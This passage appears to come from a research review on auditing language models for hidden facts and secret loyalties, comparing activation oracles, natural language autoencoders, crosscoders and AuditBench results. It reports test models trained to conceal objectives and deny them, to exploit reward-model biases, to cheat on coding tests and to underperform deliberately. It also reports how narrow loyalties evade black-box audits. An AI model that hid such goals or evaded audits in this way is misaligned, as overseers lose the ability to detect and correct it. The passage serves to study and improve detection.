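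### Controls for a verbaliser's answer

The simplest control is to give the same question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the verbaliser, without any activations. If the copy gives the same answer, the activations may have added nothing. As with probes, the auditor can also test a copy of the target saved before it could have learned the fact.

Li and colleagues recommend testing verbalisers on facts that only the target model could have learned, either because researchers added them by fine-tuning or because the target's training data are more recent. They also suggest using questions that the verbaliser and the target answer differently. If the verbaliser switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations, it has probably extracted some information from them.

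Answers to a two-way question can favour the last option, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks it in both orders and averages the results. It would also help to ask, as a control, about secrets the target doesn't have. If an oracle answers that a model is hiding the user's gender, it should be less likely to give that answer about an ordinary model.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the reconstruction explicit. One model turns the activation into text, and a separate model with fixed weights answers questions from that text, so an auditor can see what the answer is based on. They report recovering up to 9.3 percentage points more details than the best earlier method. But the reconstruction is meant to recover the source text, so a secret that never appeared there might be lost when the activation is turned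 into text.

### Blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, published in July 2026, found that training a verbaliser on a suspect model's activations can make it worse at finding the model's secret. Such training is an obvious remedy when the verbaliser has trouble reading the model. The study used versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". It compared verbalisers trained on the original model, on a model hiding the same word as the one under test, and on a model hiding a different word.

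| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Model hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| Model hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

*Percentage recovered from models that give hints and whose fine-tuning data contained only the word game.*

Each oracle's loss of reading ability was specific to the word hidden by the model it was trained on. When reading a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse, so a general loss of reading ability can't explain the results.

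A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could still identify the hidden word far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Removing the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word the most, which suggests that the problem arises as the oracle turns what it has read into an answer. A plausible reason is that the word left a trace in nearly every training activation, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore that trace.

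The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse instead of giving hints, which were harder for every oracle to read. All the results come from one type of model and a handful of words, but they still make it risky to rely on a verbaliser trained only on the suspect model. It is safer to compare it with one trained on an earlier version of that model, but if the model learned the fact during its initial training, there may be no usable earlier version without the fact.

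### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers the question it receives, so the auditor still needs to know what to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that describes an activation without a question, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method trains two models together, both of which start as copies of the target model. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from that text alone. After initial training on summarising text, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately.

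The score is the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain ($R^2$), so always returning the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0. The score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of training to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

Describing activations in text doesn't require anyone to label what they contain, which removes the main limitation of a probe. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Few auditors would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer, because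 a question about Russian would suggest the answer.

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about particular names or quotations, and true claims tended to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about a concealed fact this way because the fact isn't in the text. If the fact is a specific name or value, claims about it are also of the type that the method most often gets wrong.

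High reconstruction accuracy doesn't guarantee that a description is complete. If a secret left the same trace in every activation, the trace would be part of the average $\bar{h}$, and the reconstructor could learn to add it every time, even if the description never mentioned the secret. In principle, the method could therefore miss constant secrets, much as the oracles can.

The most relevant test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An automated auditor succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Auditors with the natural language autoencoder sometimes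 succeeded without access to the training data, which auditors could not do reliably with earlier tools. The autoencoder's descriptions occasionally named the Oxford study.

The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the secret-keeping model, so its own weights may also have contained information about the study. Some details in its descriptions may therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activations. This is a much bigger problem for claims about what the model represented while writing a particular answer than for an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned, because the copy could have learned about the study only from the same training.

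The method's results also depended on the layer. The output of autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models. When the auditor could search the initial training documents alone, it found the study so easily that the autoencoder gave no benefit.

### Trained secrets and concealment from ordinary training

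Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to keep one secret. Cywiński and colleagues note that their models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning, whereas commercial models go through several stages of training. A secret that develops over those stages might be spread more widely across the network and harder to read. Karvonen and colleagues similarly warn that ordinary post-training changes a model in many more ways than their narrow fine-tuning did.

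Oracles' success at recovering secret words can depend heavily on the mix of fine-tuning data. They recovered 94 percent of the words when the data contained only the word game, compared with 21 percent in Karvonen and colleagues' test, where about nine-tenths of the data was ordinary chat. The studies also used different models, words and prompts, so the data mix can't account for the whole difference. But the higher figure is a poor guide to a commercial model, in which any one secret would be a tiny part of the training data.

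Black-box methods may also look better on these models than they would on others. These models were trained to keep secrets mainly in the assistant's own replies, and prefilling gets around this. A model that had learned to conceal something across many kinds of task might keep doing so when it continues someone else's text. But concealment that no one trained deliberately might be less consistent, and repeated questions alone could expose it. The censored Chinese models are an intermediate case.

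The closest example from ordinary training is a model recognizing that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any of the resulting descriptions referred to an evaluation. The method flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations.

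These results don't show that Opus 4.6 was concealing anything, because not mentioning a suspicion is different from denying it. There is also no known answer to compare the descriptions with, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested. However, on an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the autoencoder detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 random tokens often fell outside the relevant passage.

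## From hidden facts to a favoured person or organisation

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to favour a particular person or organisation, called the principal. A model with such a loyalty might slant its advice towards one politician or play down one company's faults, and otherwise behave normally. Auditors could look for it with the methods that recover hidden facts. But a loyalty is a pattern in what the model would do, including in situations that have not come up yet, so auditors cannot check it against the output as they would a value such as a birthplace.

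### Recognition, attitude and disposition

A probe may respond strongly to a politician's name only because the model recognises it, as it does the names of thousands of public figures. The model may also associate facts or judgements with her, such as that she is honest. Neither recognition nor these associations show that the model would act in her favour, for example by giving her opponents worse advice.

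Even a clear attitude in the hidden states may not be the model's own. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) finds that activations contain information about people's political preferences that the model's output doesn't fully show, but stresses that this does not imply that models hold political beliefs. A model that predicts what voters will say has to represent their admiration for a candidate. An auditor can test whose attitude a probe is tracking by replacing a supporter in the text with an opponent. If the probe's score falls, it is tracking the attitude of the person described.

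Attitudes can also depend on who the model is told it is. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models were told which model they were, and they associated positive words more strongly with that model's company. A false identity reversed the preference. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, preferred Ramp AI, the invented company said to have trained it. A preference that one sentence in the prompt can reverse is poor evidence that a model is loyal to a fixed principal.

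Evidence of a disposition has to come from comparing behaviour across cases that differ only in who benefits. In an example from *Value Leakage* (2026), a user is deciding whether to leave one employer for another, and the model's maker is sometimes the current employer and sometimes the one making the offer. A model that favours its maker should lean towards staying in the first case and leaving in the second, while a model that tends to recommend change would lean towards leaving in both. Single answers are much less informative. As *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) points out, a writer can change the impression a speech leaves by putting the praise before or after the criticism.

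Commercial models show some partiality of this kind. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) estimates how differently models treat controversies about the company that made them. On its scale, where zero means no partiality, Grok 4.20 scored 0.183, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.037 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031. Llama 4 Maverick's score of 0.017 was not clearly different from zero. These results describe behaviour and don't establish that anyone deliberately trained the partiality in or that the models conceal it.

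### Changing the representation

To connect a representation to behaviour, researchers change it and watch what the model does. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this after comparing the activations of two models from different developers. A crosscoder learns a common list of features that reconstructs both models' hidden states. Their version reserves some features for each model:

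$$
\hat{x}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B
$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its directions in the two models. The set $I_S$ contains the shared features, while $I_A$ and $I_B$ contain those that can help reconstruct only model A or only model B, respectively. This comparison doesn't require anyone to name a suspected principal in advance.

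When comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, the method found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Adding the Party feature's direction to Qwen's hidden states produced propaganda. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but subtracting the direction led it to answer more truthfully. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama. With the direction added, Qwen still produced text about the Chinese Communist Party when the prompts concerned other countries, so the feature wasn't for propaganda in general.

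Subtracting the direction is more informative than adding it. Adding a direction strongly enough can make a model behave in ways it never would otherwise, but subtracting one changes ordinary behaviour only if the direction was contributing to it or if the subtraction damages the model, which researchers can check separately.

Other features show why the test is necessary. One in Qwen was active on text about Falun Gong but had no consistent effect on the output, so it more likely reflects recognition of the topic than a disposition towards it. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, an automated system labelled a feature "OpenAI". Strengthening it made the model identify itself as ChatGPT, so an auditor who relied on the label might have mistaken a feature related to the model's identity for a favourable view of the company.

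Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method assigns to one model don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They also expected to find political features, because earlier research had documented the censorship. The broad Party feature appeared in all five training runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three. The crosscoder learned from ordinary web text and chat, so a loyalty that is inactive on such text might not produce a feature.

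*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a cleaner result with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing the features that the audit had found reduced the share of answers showing the objectives from 100 percent to zero, averaged over two models. However, the audit used transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the objectives. It therefore shows that auditors can use activations to explain favouritism they already know how to elicit, which is easier than finding favouritism they have never seen.

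### Conversation-based audits of a narrow loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) tested how well auditors could find a loyalty through conversation alone. It used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each trained to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and to behave as an ordinary assistant otherwise. At each of five levels of information, the researchers questioned the models directly, started their replies for them, and had them continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation. They counted a detection when the model admitted the loyalty or acted on it.

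| What the auditor knew | Loyalty detected |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When this loyalty is active, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Whom it favours, but not when it is active | 0–17%, depending on the method and model |
| Both | 18% for the 7B model |

*Share of replies to fixed sets of prompts, after checks by hand.*

The zeros cover 1,350 replies from the three models. When the auditor knew the principal's identity, about 5 percent of replies revealed the loyalty, most often in response to direct questions. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations, did no better. Its scores for the trained models were close to those for the untrained ones until it was given both the principal's identity and the circumstances.

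Knowing the circumstances alone did not help, because the loyalty also depended on the politician. In test conversations where both matched, the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the circumstances were absent and at most 1 percent when the conversation concerned a different politician. On everyday conversations, the models' output probabilities were almost the same as before training, so the loyalty barely affects the ordinary behaviour an auditor would sample.

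Suppose that one audit conversation in 10,000 contains the right combination, and that the loyalty then shows 70 percent of the time. An auditor who holds 1,000 conversations has only about a 7 percent chance of seeing it even once, and could easily mistake a single instance for an ordinary error.

Even with full information, Petri elicited apparently loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the trained models, but also in 70 percent of those with the untrained 1.5B model. Without that comparison, an auditor would have wrongly judged the untrained model to be loyal. A better test was to replace the politician with four others. On the 7B model, the fixed prompts produced loyal behaviour 18 percent of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent for the others.

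The samples were small, at 30 replies per combination of method, model and level. The loyalty was also unusually narrow, since it often failed to appear even when Petri was given all the information. A broader loyalty would presumably appear more often in conversation. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that read activations, though they suggest that these may work when conversation fails.

### Audits that read activations

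*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on activation-based audits. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent investigates each model and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any guess describes the real behaviour.

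With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools used only text. They ran large batches of varied prompts through methods such as prefilling, and raised the rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered the agent's performance on the models most thoroughly trained to deny their behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark and put the best activation-based tool at 44 percent overall.

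The results behind these averages vary widely. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. For the models that flattered Anthropic's staff, the closest case to favouring a company, no activation-based tool helped. With a text-based tool that made the models write the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the pro-Russian models to develop their tools, so success on those models would be weaker evidence that the tools work on an unfamiliar loyalty.

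Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to understand it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The same problem would arise in a scan for loyalty, because an active feature for a politician doesn't indicate what the model would do for her or when. A stronger agent might well make better use of the same evidence.

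Human teams have had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective of exploiting reward models, and sparse autoencoders were among the available tools. In another exercise, ten methods, including probes, failed to reliably identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Shenoy and colleagues had the model describe itself. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, on hundreds of models with known behaviours. Adding it to a new model makes that model report what it has learned. The agent succeeded on 59 percent of *AuditBench* with the adapter, and they report 53 percent with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected an error in some of their models and report 58.0 percent for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

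The adapter worked less well on behaviours that were already in the model it was trained on. For two such behaviours, including the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, correct reports fell from 22–26 percent of answers to 8–10 percent. The adapter may therefore be less likely to report a loyalty that a developer builds in from the start. It also often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, especially ones from its own training examples.

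As with the secret-keeping models, these rates depend on how the researchers trained the test models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 61 small models, each trained to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They varied the training method but adjusted it so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation Oracles, the logit lens and two other methods still worked much better on some of these models than on others, and often worked worst on those with the most realistic training.

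### One principal among 5,000 names

Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often a tool would flag a model that has none. In a search for a principal, those false positives matter more than the detection rate.

As an illustration, suppose that an auditor scans 5,000 names, exactly one of which is the principal. The test flags the real principal 90 percent of the time (its sensitivity) and flags any other name 1 percent of the time (its false-positive rate). It will flag about 50 innocent names, so the chance that a flagged name is the principal is

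$$
\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 4{,}999} \approx 0.018
$$

or less than 2 percent. This assumes that the model has a principal at all. If only one model in 100 did, the figure would be about 0.02 percent.

Such a scan could still help narrow the search. Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could in principle test every combination of principal and circumstances, but that this would require too many resources. With 5,000 names, 20 possible circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, the auditor would need two million conversations. Testing only the 51 or so flagged names would take about 20,000, but with a one-in-ten chance that the scan has already missed the principal.

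A second test with the same error rates would also help, if its errors were independent of the first. On average, both tests would flag about 0.5 innocent names, and a name flagged by both would be the principal about 62 percent of the time. But two tests that read the same activations will probably make many of the same mistakes. A behavioural comparison, such as asking the model to choose between the flagged politician and similar ones, is more likely to make different mistakes.

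### Famous names

Fame is one likely source of shared mistakes. Training data contains far more text about a president than about a local councillor, so the president's name activates more facts and opinions in the model. A probe for praise or importance could pick up this difference even if the model would not act in favour of either person. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models rated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, most positively, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and then Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was less widely known. Three people are too few to separate the effect of fame from that of their other differences, but the order suggests that familiarity influenced the ratings.

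The average false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 names are famous, and the test wrongly flags 15 percent of them but only about 0.26 percent of the rest. The overall rate is still 1 percent, yet about 38 of the 50 false alarms are famous people. Raising the threshold to remove them makes the test more likely to miss an obscure principal, whose name may already produce a weak signal. The model may also confuse an obscure person with a better-known namesake, as happened with the entity lens, and the scan could then flag the wrong person.

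An auditor can reduce the distortion by comparing each name with equally well-known people of the same kind, and then comparing the result with an earlier version of the model:

$$
D(e) = \left[s_1(e) - \bar{s}_1\right] - \left[s_0(e) - \bar{s}_0\right]
$$

Here $s_1(e)$ is the test's score for name $e$ in the model under audit, $s_0(e)$ is its score in the earlier version, and the barred terms are the averages for the comparable names. A politician who has always been famous scores highly in both versions, so most of the effect of fame cancels. The comparison could also make an obscure principal easier to notice, if the training that created the loyalty also strengthened the model's representation of the name. The comparison can fail, because a politician who won an election between the two versions would also stand out, and the earlier version may already have had the loyalty.

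### Who can read the activations

Anyone can download open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen and run a probe, a crosscoder or an Activation Oracle on them. Only their developers can do this on the leading closed models. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention, for example, that Anthropic compared the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at different stages of training to track how it came to recognise tests.

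The arrangement is weakest when the developer is a suspect. Company leaders who wanted a model to favour them would also control who may inspect it. An outside auditor would need access that the company can't withdraw when the results are unwelcome, and proof that the inspected model is the one the public uses.

Access to the training data may be as valuable as access to the activations. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate random samples of conversations from mostly harmless training mixtures for signs of a planted loyalty. Of the 15 conversations that received the highest rating, 9 came from the planted material. These numbers are small, and an attacker could disguise the data better, but an investigator can learn from one suspicious conversation whom to ask about and in what circumstances.

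The comparisons in *Corporate Loyalty* and *Value Leakage* need only a model's answers, so anyone can repeat them on a closed model. They can reveal a bias that appears across many ordinary questions. For a loyalty as narrow as the one in Lamerton and Roger's models, an outsider would have to guess both the principal and the circumstances in which the loyalty appears. Some of the text-based tools that did best on *AuditBench* also require more than a chat window, because they write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format, and a provider can block both.
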